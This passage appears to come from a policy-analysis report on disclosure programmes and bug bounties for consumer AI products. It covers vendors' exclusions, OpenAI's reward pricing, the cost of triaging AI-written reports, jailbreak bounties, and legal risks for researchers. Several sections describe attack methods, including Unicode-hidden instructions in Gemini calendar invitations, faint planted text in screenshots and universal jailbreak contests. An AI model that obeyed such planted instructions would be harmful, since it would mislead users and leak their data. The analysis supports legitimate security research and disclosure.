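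Researchers whose reports fall outside a company's scope can turn to 0DIN, a programme run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. It pays for flaws in other companies' AI products, including Atlas, Comet and Copilot. The people who run disclosure programmes have not agreed on which flaws should count. 0DIN marks "prompt extraction", getting a model to reveal its standing instructions, as not applicable for OpenAI's GPT-5 models and for Grok, while HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies, gives leaks of those instructions as an example of an AI security vulnerability.

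The number of companies taking part is growing. According to tianpan.co (2026), a practitioner's blog, HackerOne counted 270% more programmes with AI in scope in 2025. The figure covers only one platform's customers and is given without a starting number, so it is better evidence of growth than of its scale.

### The reasons for exclusion

The Edinburgh researchers also recorded why vendors exclude AI flaws. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five cited poor reproducibility, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the flaw. Google added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

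The demand for impact is reasonable for much of what researchers send, such as OpenAI's example of a jailbreak that makes a model swear or repeat something anyone could find with a search engine. But most vendors mean security impact, which excludes some dangerous flaws. Kumma, the talking bear, told testers how to light a match. This is an obvious danger to a child, but a report about it would not qualify because no data leaked and nobody lost an account. Security impact can also be hard to prove, because OpenAI and Anthropic both tell researchers not to look at other people's data. Researchers can usually solve this by using a second account of their own. That would not have helped Uzonyi, who could not tell whose data ChatGPT was showing him, or whether it was anyone's.

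Reproducibility matters because a model can produce a convincing leak once and never again, and staff cannot investigate every odd answer. But companies have to choose a threshold, and OpenAI's, at 50%, is high. If a planted instruction works one time in twenty and an attacker emails it to 1,000 people whose assistants each read it once, about 50 of them lose data, yet the attack falls far below the threshold. GPT-Red's fake reasoning trick would have easily met the threshold on GPT-5.1 but would miss it on GPT-5.6 Sol.

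An attack that works exactly half the time meets the threshold, but if a staff member tries it ten times, there is about a 38% chance that it will succeed fewer than five times and appear to fall short. A better rule would combine the success rate with the number of people exposed and the harm to each. That would take staff more time than applying a simple cut-off, which is probably why OpenAI chose the cut-off.

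OpenAI is right that it cannot fix flaws in the model directly, but this is also true of some flaws it accepts reports about. It expects never to solve prompt injection fully, yet it has paid for reports of it since March. These reports are useful because a company can often close the route by which data leaves, as OpenAI did when it shut down the service behind Check Point's attack. Jailbreaks are harder to address because there may be no route to close, but companies use them to retrain models and test filters. Both OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks about biological weapons, so they evidently find such reports worth having when the potential harm is serious enough. OpenAI's argument supports handling jailbreaks in a different programme with different measures of success, but it is a weak reason for not accepting reports of them.

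Google's point about the user's own session holds when someone persuades a chatbot to insult them, but not when the session puts someone else at risk. A user may want a convincing scam message to send to another person. The AI panda toy that PIRG tested kept its earlier conversations, so one child's session could affect a sibling's. Google makes a better, separate argument that fully preventing jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible".

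The two remaining reasons, expected behaviour and low risk, both depend on who gets to accept a risk. Skyscanner, the travel-search company, considers some problems "acceptable behavior from LLM models". GitHub accepts a low risk to make its product easier to use. Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software may then run those files. Anthropic considers the user who switched the mode on responsible for the result. This seems fair to a programmer who chose that mode. It would be much less fair to a parent who bought a toy, because the parent made no such choice and may not know there was one.

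The best reply to all these exclusions, which Piao and colleagues set out in their discussion, is that a leak matters whatever caused it. If an attacker obtains private messages, the company should want to know about it, whether the attacker used a database command or a sentence in an email. On this view, AI needs few special rules, because companies should judge a flaw by whether it broke a security property and ignore the mechanism. The 91% acceptance rate suggests that vendors already agree when flaws are described this way, and Google's and OpenAI's newer programmes follow the same principle for prompt injection.

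The principle is less useful for harmful answers. Piao and colleagues observe that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter, and suggest that AI differs because people expect it to do more to prevent harm. A chatbot also plays a larger part than a spell-checker, since it writes the letter. But even if its maker is responsible for what it writes, it is hard to say exactly when the product is broken. According to tianpan.co, an access control "either holds or it doesn't", whereas a chatbot's specification is to respond helpfully. An engineer can tell whether a stranger opened a private chat, but whether an answer about knives was unsuitable depends on who asked, which the company may not know.

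### Hidden text in Gemini

Google and the security firm FireTail disagreed about a case that falls between a leak and a bad answer. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters that screens do not display. An attacker can use them to write a message that a person cannot see but a language model may read. In September 2025 FireTail told Google that Gemini followed instructions hidden this way. For example, a calendar invitation could look normal to its recipient while Gemini described a different organiser or passed on a link from the attacker.

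Google declined to treat this hidden-text attack as a vulnerability, on the grounds that an attacker could use it only for social engineering, or deceiving a person into doing something harmful. There is a decent case for that, since the attack works only if someone believes the false details and clicks the link, and an attacker could put the same lie in a visible email. If every successful deception counted as a flaw in the product that displayed it, email providers would have to accept a report for each phishing message.

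But the hidden text removes the victim's usual defence of looking at the message. A suspicious user who opens the invitation to check Gemini's summary finds nothing wrong. The user also has more reason to trust Gemini, a Google product, than a stranger's email. FireTail warned that the risk grows when an assistant can search an inbox, because hidden instructions could then direct it to collect private information without any need to deceive the user.

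The standard reasons for exclusion fit this case badly, because the attack affects somebody other than the attacker and has an unusually direct fix. A program can delete the invisible characters before the model reads them, though this would also break a few flag emoji that use the same characters. The attack did not work on ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot in FireTail's tests, so a defence was evidently practical. Deleting the characters would stop this version of the attack but not planted text in general, since an attacker could still use tiny letters or, as Brave did with Comet's screenshots, faint blue text on a yellow background.

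Earlier that year Google had accepted the calendar attacks by Nassi and colleagues, which also began with planted text in an invitation. Those attacks opened windows and stole emails, while FireTail's main example only misled the reader, so Google was fairly consistent in judging attacks by what they did. But an attack's harm can depend on which tools the victim has connected, which the finder cannot know. The same planted text may only mislead one user and empty another's inbox. 0DIN does not settle the matter, since it accepts reports on Gemini in Google Workspace, Google's office software, but marks prompt injection there as "N/A" without giving a reason.

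### Incidents and the harms that companies exclude

The Edinburgh researchers compared the policies with the AI Incident Database. Of its 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, about 320 involved vendors in their sample. Content harms made up 41% of those (26% discrimination and toxic content, 15% misinformation), yet only about 5% of vendors accepted reports about such harms. OpenAI accounted for roughly a fifth of the company mentions in the incidents, and its policy put content problems strictly out of scope.

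The two percentages measure different things, so the large gap between them is not necessarily a mismatch. One is a share of incidents, and the other is a share of vendors, most of which had no recorded incidents. Some of the incidents also involved no flaw to report in the usual sense. If a campaigner uses an image generator to make a misleading picture of an opponent, the tool has done what its user asked, and a bug report would give its maker little to fix.

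The database also depends on what journalists and volunteers notice. A false story has an effect only if people see it, so somebody usually notices it, and a political one is likely to reach the news. A chat history can be stolen without anyone noticing. The database therefore probably overstates how common misinformation is compared with security breaches.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose a content harm is v times as likely to enter the database as any other incident. If content harms are 41% of the recorded incidents, their true share is

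41 / (41 + 59v)

If v = 2, the true share is about 26%, and if v = 4, it is about 15%. The real value of v is unknown and may differ among content harms, since a public deepfake attracts reporters, while a companion bot's bad advice to a lonely teenager may never become public. Misinformation is probably overcounted and private harm undercounted, so the 41% could be too high or too low.

Piao and colleagues recommend a dedicated channel for reports of content harm, monitoring of trends, and enough data for outside researchers to study the harm themselves. They regard OpenAI's published reports on malicious use of its products as a step in that direction. They do not recommend that vendors pay for reports of content harm. A form or an email address can serve as the channel, but outsiders could check what happens to the reports only if companies published how many arrived, what they concerned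 and how many led to a change.

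## Bug bounties, prices and invalid reports

A company can accept reports of flaws without paying for them. Companies that do pay run a bug bounty, which is a disclosure programme with a price list. The company checks each report and pays only if the flaw is real, falls within the programme's scope and is new to the company. A researcher therefore earns nothing for a month of work that finds no flaws, or for a serious flaw that somebody else reported the day before.

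Suppose a researcher who spends 60 hours on a chatbot has a one-in-five chance of finding a valid flaw, and that someone else has already reported a quarter of such flaws. Her chance of earning anything is 0.2 × 0.75, or 15%. With a $5,000 reward, she earns $750 on average, or $12.50 an hour. With a $30,000 reward, she earns $75 an hour. In both cases, she has an 85% chance of earning nothing for her 60 hours. A consultant would charge for those hours whatever the result, which is why bounties look cheap to the companies that run them.

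The company that buys a report also decides whether it is valid. Only the company can see the list of flaws it already knew about, so a researcher told that her report is a duplicate has to take the company's word for it. Duplicate rejections will become more common as companies use their own AI agents to search their code. A company that lied about duplicates would probably lose its best contributors once they compared their experiences, but a mistaken or lazy rejection is much harder to spot.

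### OpenAI's new prices

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards. According to Pogorelec, the midpoints of its price ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI now calculates a reward by multiplying four numbers:

reward = base × priority × quality × loyalty

OpenAI's base reward depends on severity, up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. The priority bonus applies to newly launched features that OpenAI wants people to test, and the quality bonus rewards a reliable proof of concept. The loyalty bonus has five tiers, and the highest is called 31337 (hacker spelling for "elite"). Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, lists the multipliers for priority and quality, and OpenAI's totals imply a multiplier of 1.15 for the top loyalty tier.

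| OpenAI's example | Base | Priority | Quality | Loyalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-click takeover of a ChatGPT account | $30,000 | 1.30 | 1.15 | 1.15 | $51,577 |
| Exceptional critical flaw | $100,000 | 1.30 | 1.15 | 1.15 | $171,925 |

The three bonuses compound, so together they add 72% rather than 60%. The French site Clubic notes that both totals are illustrations and that OpenAI has paid neither. It also reports that the takeover would previously have earned $6,500.

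OpenAI's new bounty terms change the payment for ordinary critical flaws more than the maximum payout. The base for these flaws is now $30,000 before any bonus, 4.6 times the old $6,500. The maximum had already risen from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). New bonuses raise it to $172,000. A newcomer who writes an excellent report about an older feature would get up to $34,500, if the lowest loyalty tier adds nothing. That is about two-thirds of what a top-tier regular could earn for the same flaw in a new feature.

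How OpenAI classifies a flaw affects the maximum reward more than the bonuses do. Moving from critical to exceptional multiplies the maximum base reward by 3.3, while all the bonuses together multiply it by 1.7. Punto Informatico gives the example of an exceptional flaw that lets someone read users' messages. The flaw Parameter Labs found in October, for which OpenAI paid $5,000, could fairly be described the same way.

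OpenAI paid Parameter Labs $5,000 on 26 October, a week before it announced the new prices, but it promised to revisit rewards from the 30 days before the announcement, which go back to 3 October. The recalculation counts only the base and loyalty awards. If OpenAI now valued the flaw at the full $30,000, it would owe the team another $25,000, or $29,500 if the team held the top loyalty tier. Either total would be less than the $51,577 in OpenAI's example. Punto Informatico cites the $5,000 as evidence of OpenAI's low prices but does not mention a top-up. Two days before the increase, Willison complained that the reward was cheap, but a scheme with this many parts must have been in preparation for longer.

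Hacktron, whose researchers took over OpenAI employees' accounts, has no such claim. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI paid the team $6,500 on 1 September, two months before the change. OpenAI said the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse", the company whose forum software contained the first flaw in the chain. This is a reasonable way to divide the cost, but it undervalues chained attacks, because each company pays only for the flaw in its own product and the danger comes from the whole chain. The same reasoning may help explain the $5,000 for Parameter Labs, whose attack also needed a weakness in MathLive and another in an outside website.

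### What other companies pay

In 2025 Meta paid the researcher Sandeep Hodkasia $10,000 for a flaw that let anyone read private conversations with its chatbot, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025). That is twice what Parameter Labs received for reporting a comparable exposure, although that one required victims to open a link.

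HackerOne recommends that companies pay at least $5,000 for a critical AI flaw, or $10,000 if others have already tested the product thoroughly. HackerOne sells bounty programmes, so it wants prices high enough to attract researchers and low enough that customers sign up. By its scale, OpenAI's old rewards were close to the minimum for a little-tested product, even though ChatGPT has clearly been tested a lot.

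*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the rules at three AI developers. According to the post, Google's maximum for an AI flaw is $20,000, paid only for the most serious kind of flaw in one of its most important products. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, published two new price lists in July 2026, one for the public and one for researchers it invites.

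| Programme | What earns the maximum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Exceptional critical flaw | $100,000, or $171,925 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreak | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreak | $35,000 |
| GitHub, by invitation | Critical flaw | $30,000 or more |
| Google, AI products | Most serious flaw in a top product | $20,000 |
| GitHub, public | Critical flaw | $10,000 |

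Companies usually pay far less than these maximums, which are as much advertisements as prices. OpenAI's security programme paid an average reward of $590.95 over the three months before DIGIT, a technology news site, looked at it in March 2026. Google paid $17 million in 2025, according to a SecurityWeek headline, but that figure covers all its programmes, from phones to browsers.

Even the higher prices are small compared with the harm that a good report prevents. Suppose a flaw has a 5% chance of leading to a breach that does $40 million of harm, and the company would bear a quarter of that harm. A report that prevents the breach is then worth $500,000 to the company. It doesn't have to pay nearly that much, because a flaw in ChatGPT has few lawful buyers, mainly OpenAI, though Mozilla's 0DIN buys some kinds. Criminals might pay more, but most researchers would not sell to them. So the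 price mostly reflects the amount needed to get skilled people to examine ChatGPT instead of something else.

### What a bounty buys

The classic study of bug bounties, *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013) by Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner, examined the Chrome and Firefox programmes. Over about three years, Google paid roughly $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid roughly $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. These made up about a quarter of the vulnerabilities fixed in each browser. Each programme cost about as much as one extra security engineer and found more flaws than any single employee had.

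Mozilla paid a flat $3,000, while Google's rewards varied and averaged a little under $1,200, with much larger sums for outstanding work. Google got over 2.5 times as many flaws for about the same money. Chrome and Firefox differ in other ways, so pricing may not explain the whole gap, but the result suggests that many researchers will accept a low average reward for a chance at a large one. OpenAI's rewards also vary, with much larger sums for outstanding work.

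The public record is thinner for consumer AI services. DIGIT counted 417 rewarded flaws in OpenAI's security programme by March 2026, about three years after it opened. If the recent average reward had applied throughout, OpenAI would have spent about $246,000 on all of them, less than two exceptional findings would cost under the new scheme. Given that average, most of the 417 were probably minor. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of its serious flaws these reports represent, so there is no equivalent of the Chrome study's most useful number, the share of fixed flaws that outsiders found.

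The Chrome and Firefox figures also leave out the time engineers spent checking invalid reports. That work was easier to ignore in 2013, when writing a plausible report took hours.

### The cost of checking

In January 2026 the developers of cURL, the data-transfer program, ended their bounty after AI tools flooded them with false reports. The project will also not help researchers claim rewards from anyone else, according to the developers' notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its own open-source products, blaming "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". Google gave no numbers, and this describes only the automated reports, so the share of valid reports in the whole queue could be higher. Google still accepts reports on open-source supply chains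 and pointed researchers to its other programmes. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

A simple formula shows why a bounty can become unaffordable even when the company never pays for a false report. Let B be the reward, c the cost of checking one report, and v the share of reports that are valid. For each valid report the staff must check 1/v reports, so each one costs the company

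B + c/v

Suppose the reward is $2,000 and checking a report takes two hours at $100 an hour:

| Share of reports that are valid | Reports checked for each valid one | Cost of checking | Total cost of each valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $400 | $2,400 |
| 20% | 5 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| 5% | 20 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| 1% | 100 | $20,000 | $22,000 |

At 50%, most of the money goes to the researcher. At 1%, the company spends ten times as much on sorting as on rewards.

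The delay may do more damage than the expense. If a team can check 50 reports a week and 200 arrive, its backlog grows by 150 a week. After four weeks the backlog is 600 reports, or 12 weeks' work. A new report as serious as Parameter Labs' would wait behind them, and users would stay exposed in the meantime.

AI has also changed researchers' incentives. When a report took 60 hours of work, the risk of earning nothing discouraged people from sending weak ones. If an AI can write a report for $5 and the reward is $30,000, submitting it is profitable on average whenever its chance of success is better than one in 6,000. Higher rewards therefore attract more weak reports as well as more skilled researchers.

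The same tools also find real flaws. Hacktron's researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and reached OpenAI's internal code in under 72 hours. TechRadar reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed 79 flaws in March 2026 and 966 in September, and links the increase to AI models such as Mythos. The timing fits that explanation, but a count of fixes cannot show who found the flaws or how. A company that ignored all AI-written reports would miss valid ones.

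Valid reports can overload a team as well. In May Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", largely because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. A duplicate report is accurate but of no use to the company. If ten people find the same flaw in the same week, the company has ten reports to check and each finder has a one-in-ten chance of the reward.

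So far the strain has been worst for free software, whose maintainers are often volunteers with no staff to sort reports. None of the three suppliers that cut back their bug bounties in 2026 (cURL, GitHub and Google's open-source team) did so for a chatbot, but fewer rewards for finding flaws in free software would indirectly affect the consumer AI services built on it. cURL now relies instead on Trail of Bits' programme, in which the security firm's own staff sort real bugs from false ones for cURL and other projects.

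### Proof, reputation and invitation

OpenAI pays 15% more for a reproducible demonstration, or up to $4,500 on a $30,000 base. Clubic notes that OpenAI does not present the bonus as a defence against AI-written reports, though it would work as one. A stricter programme would refuse any report without a working proof. In the example above, with 5% of reports valid, if this rule let staff reject a false report in three minutes at a cost of $5, the 19 false reports for each valid one would cost $95 instead of $3,800. Each valid report would then cost the company $2,295 instead of $6,000.

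Requiring proof shifts work from the company to the researcher, who knows the attack best and can usually do the work more easily. This works well for a flaw like Parameter Labs', which ran the same way each time. It is much harder for someone like Uzonyi, who could not tell whether ChatGPT's answer was a leak or an invention. By his account on Bugcrowd, he had to get his report reopened before OpenAI accepted it and paid him $2,000. His account of a "triage failure" is one side of the story, but the payment suggests that the report had merit, and a strict proof requirement would have excluded it permanently.

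GitHub has gone furthest in sorting researchers rather than reports. Since 27 July 2026, it has run a public programme alongside a permanent invitation-only one (GitHub, 2026). Members of the invitation-only programme get faster answers, closer contact with GitHub's engineers and much higher rewards. To qualify, a researcher needs a certain number of valid findings at one level of severity.

| Severity | Public reward | Members' reward | Findings needed to qualify | Public rewards for those findings | The same findings at members' rates |
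|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 | $1,750 | $7,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 | $8,000 | $30,000 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000+ | 1 | $10,000 | $30,000+ |

The last two columns show how much it costs a newcomer to become a member. A newcomer with two high-severity findings gives up $30,000 compared with a member, and one with four medium findings gives up $22,000. Qualifying with seven minor findings costs the least, which seems slightly at odds with the company's statement that researchers will "earn more by submitting better". GitHub also replaced its price ranges with fixed sums, because it found that ranges create uncertainty for researchers and extra work for staff. OpenAI kept ranges and added three multipliers, so its researchers will find it harder to predict what a flaw will earn.

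GitHub also limits how many reports a newcomer can send. HackerOne, which hosts the programme, scores researchers on their record, and those below GitHub's threshold get up to four initial submissions. If an honest beginner's reports are valid 30% of the time, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. For someone sending raw AI output that is valid 2% of the time, it is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. The limit is therefore quite a good filter, unless the spammer opens new accounts, but it would also exclude about a quarter of honest beginners, some of whom would have improved.

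That loss will matter more over time, because every regular contributor starts as a beginner. GitHub says it wants its public programme to feed the private one, but the cut in public rewards works against this. A skilled researcher with no history at GitHub can now earn three times as much for a critical flaw in ChatGPT as for one in GitHub. Loyalty tiers also favour established researchers, but less sharply. OpenAI's top tier adds 15% to rewards and excludes no one, though it does little to reduce the backlog of reports.

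### Paying for jailbreaks and unsafe answers

A price list works only if staff can tell whether a reported flaw is real and new. This is difficult with jailbreaks, because people disagree about which answers are harmful and any successful prompt can be reworded in thousands of ways. Companies have got round this by using a fixed set of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) used ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten from a fresh chat without triggering its moderation, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. Staff could check the answers against the questions, and OpenAI avoided paying for rewordings by paying only the first winner.

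Prices have risen since. Anthropic's maximum went from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and then to $35,000. OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 in July. By then, the Effective Altruism Forum post had described an exam of only five questions. Rising prices could mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that they matter more now that models have more knowledge of biology. Both are probably true, and the two explanations cannot be separated using prices alone.

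*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, reports that 183 invited people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an Anthropic prototype that screened a model's inputs and outputs. None found a universal jailbreak, although the prototype also refused many harmless requests. In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack an improved version for a week. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, so the payments averaged roughly $15 per hour worked, though only four people received any money.

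Participants in the open week found a universal jailbreak, which the invited group had not. This doesn't prove that open programmes are better, because the improved version refused fewer requests and may have been easier to beat. It does show that the invited group's failure was weak evidence that no universal jailbreak existed. Anthropic and OpenAI have since limited their jailbreak programmes to accepted applicants with relevant experience. There is good reason for this, because a working method for extracting weapons information is dangerous if it spreads, but it excludes people who could have found one without that experience. A compromise suggested in the forum post is to have applicants without credentials try their ideas in a test environment first.

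OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which covers hijacked agents and similar harms, offers up to $7,500 but has paid very little. DIGIT found two rewards in the programme's first days, averaging $500. Later in 2026 the forum post counted six rewards in all, with an average over the previous three months of $250, the minimum. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but also suggests that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly. OpenAI publishes no list of accepted and rejected reports, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Gray Swan's contest results make robustness hard to accept as the whole explanation.

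The programme's rules probably discourage people too. SecurityWeek reports that the top reward requires a reproducible problem of high severity and clear recommended steps or mitigations. Recommending a repair for a model is much harder than suggesting a change to a website's code, and few skilled people will spend a week trying for an average of $250.

The forum post proposes that OpenAI drop its requirement that an attack work at least half the time, and perhaps accept a single success. The argument is strong for weapons information, because a terrorist may need only one good answer. For everything else, the triage formula is a serious objection, because a report that staff cannot reproduce takes longer to check and is less likely to be valid, which raises c and lowers v. An exam avoids this problem because staff can mark a single transcript in minutes.

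For milder harms, HackerOne recommends a similar approach, which it calls flags. A company names an outcome in advance, such as an image generator producing a picture that contains blood, and sets a fixed price for it, perhaps $250, however many prompts can produce it. Gray Swan's contests instead cap the cost by fixing the prize money at the start. The late 2025 contest paid $40,000 for 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 each. If the useful unit is the strategy, the 27 strategies behind those attacks cost about $1,500 each, still far less than any of the universal jailbreak prizes.

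Flags could suit AI toys. A toy maker could list a few outcomes it never wants, such as instructions for lighting a match, and pay adults to try to elicit them in hour-long conversations. PIRG did this work without payment from any toy maker, and the toys failed in the long conversations. The maker would need someone to listen to the recordings, which a small company may not want to fund, and it would have to admit that its toy might say such things. A flag also needs a single answer that a tester can point to. Common Sense Media complains that toys encourage children to become emotionally attached to them, but that attachment builds up over weeks, and an outside tester could not demonstrate it in a bounty report.

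## Legal risk and blocked access for outside researchers

A company that offers a bounty invites researchers to test its product. Many testers have no such invitation, since more than a third of the vendors in the Edinburgh study had not published even an email address for reports. A researcher can open an account on one of these vendors' companion chatbots in a minute, but the closer she gets to a serious flaw, the more action the company or a prosecutor could take against her.

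### Losing the account

A researcher who signs up for a consumer AI service accepts the company's terms of service, a contract that usually lists things customers may not ask the model to do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI developers. The terms for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited jailbreaks and other ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The developers did not make clear when they would allow exceptions for research, so a researcher who tried a jailbreak to report it risked losing her account or facing a lawsuit.

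Companies are more likely to close a researcher's account than to sue, because closing an account costs little and needs no court. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, though they withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned him repeatedly, including from two accounts he had opened to finish the work, and kept his subscription fees.

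Account bans can also limit what the public knows about a service. *Masterkey*, a 2023 study of jailbreaks, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main tests partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. The study therefore covers ChatGPT in much more detail than Ernie, for reasons unrelated to which was safer.

### Getting around a block

A researcher may open a second account if the company bans her, or look for a way around a limit on how many messages she can send. Either act raises the question of whether section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) applies. This US law prohibits bypassing technical measures, such as the encryption on a film, that control access to copyrighted works, including software.

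The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. Security researchers won one in 2015, but it requires either a lawfully acquired device or the permission of the system's owner. Azdoufal, who bought his talking robot, could probably rely on it to take the robot apart. A researcher who tests a chatbot on a company's servers without the company's permission meets neither condition.

IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) describes a petition by Jonathan Weiss for a new exemption covering research into bias in generative AI. Academics and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, supported a broader version for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains the refusal.

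First, the Office found that the usual techniques do not violate Section 1201. The section protects a measure only if people ordinarily have to supply information or apply a process, such as entering a key, to get access. A chatbot's safeguards do not work that way, because an almost endless variety of prompts will get an answer. A jailbreak prompt also passes through the same filters and model as any other prompt, so the researcher has not switched anything off. The Office took the same view of opening a new account after a ban, because the new login is valid, and of getting around rate limits, because a researcher can wait and try again.

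The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that advises on exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits but not about every jailbreak. It thought that a researcher bypasses a technical measure if she uses a jailbreak to extract a model's standing instructions, which the developer trained it to keep secret. The Copyright Office rejected this view, but a judge could adopt it.

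The second reason was a lack of evidence that section 1201 had stopped anyone's research. The Hacking Policy Council cited Longpre and colleagues, who had written that the law deterred researchers and had pointed to Weiss's petition as support. The Office replied that a petition for an exemption cannot itself prove the need for one. It also listed several studies in which researchers had tested jailbreaks on ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Bard without apparent trouble.

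The Office was right that the evidence was thin, but this kind of evidence is hard to collect because a student who drops an idea when the university's lawyer objects does not publish a paper about it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their account comes from informal discussions among people who chose to do such research, which leaves out those who stayed away. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) adds that laboratories with direct connections to AI companies do much of the published work. That could explain why research continues while less well-connected people hesitate. An anonymous survey would have been better evidence than either side produced.

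The Office also feared that an exemption could backfire by implying that uses outside it were illegal when they probably were not. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy treats the refusal as partly good news, because a company that threatened a researcher under section 1201 over a jailbreak prompt would now be contradicting the Copyright Office. The ruling does not affect contract law or computer-misuse law, however, and breaking encryption for research unrelated to security probably remains illegal. Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, therefore went too far when he said in Alger (2024), *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, that researchers could use the listed techniques without fear.

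For its next review, the U.S. Copyright Office accepted petitions until 24 August 2026 and published a notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October. Exemptions it renews will run from October 2027 to October 2030, so researchers have to rely on the 2024 reasoning for about another year.

### Reaching other people's data

Researchers face much greater legal risk if a test exposes someone else's conversations. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner has authorised. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue.

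In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines this research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Finding a flaw and demanding money to keep quiet does not qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before bringing any charges under the Act, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General before charging against its advice.

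Thacker and Margolis, for example, found children's private chats in Bondu's console. The department still wants to prosecute people who access others' private messages with a bad motive. But Thacker and Margolis told Bondu about the flaw and published after the repair, which fits the definition well.

The policy fits some AI research less well because its definition covers testing for a security flaw, and someone checking whether a companion bot encourages self-harm may not be doing that. In *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026), Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The gap may be smaller in practice, because the department also says that breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for federal charges, and a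 tester who only talks to a bot from her own account has usually at most broken such a restriction.

The Justice Department's policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers only federal criminal cases. JD Supra notes that it does not affect civil claims under the Act, so a company can still sue. State prosecutors do not have to follow the policy, and the department could withdraw it without asking Congress.

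Even a small chance of a lawsuit can outweigh a reward. The researcher in the bounty example earned $750 on average for her 60 hours. If she also had a 1% chance of a dispute that cost her $50,000 in legal fees, her average gain would fall to $250, or about $4 an hour. With a $30,000 reward, she would still average $4,000. A student or consumer group facing the same risk with no expected reward would lose $500 on average.

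Researchers in the UK and the EU also lack general legal protection. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 made unauthorised access a crime and, as originally passed, contained no defence for good-faith research, although individual bodies such as the Ministry of Defence promise not to pursue people who test their systems responsibly. In the EU, criminal law on hacking is largely national, so a researcher's position depends on the country. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre et al., 2025) points out that the EU already requires protection for independent research on social media platforms. That helps people who study large platforms, but it does not authorise anyone to test a toy maker's servers.

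Some tests are illegal regardless of the researcher's motive. Longpre and colleagues warn that asking an image generator for certain kinds of images can be a crime in some countries, even if the aim is to check whether the model refuses. A company cannot give permission for such tests, and Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments provide guidance or a legal exception.

### Publishing

A researcher's last legal risk comes when she publishes her findings. Officials in Missouri once threatened to sue a reporter over a security flaw in a state website. In February 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss parts of a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to produce its evidence. The Times was suing OpenAI rather than reporting a bug, but a researcher planning to publish embarrassing results could reasonably worry that a company might also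 describe her prompts as hacking.

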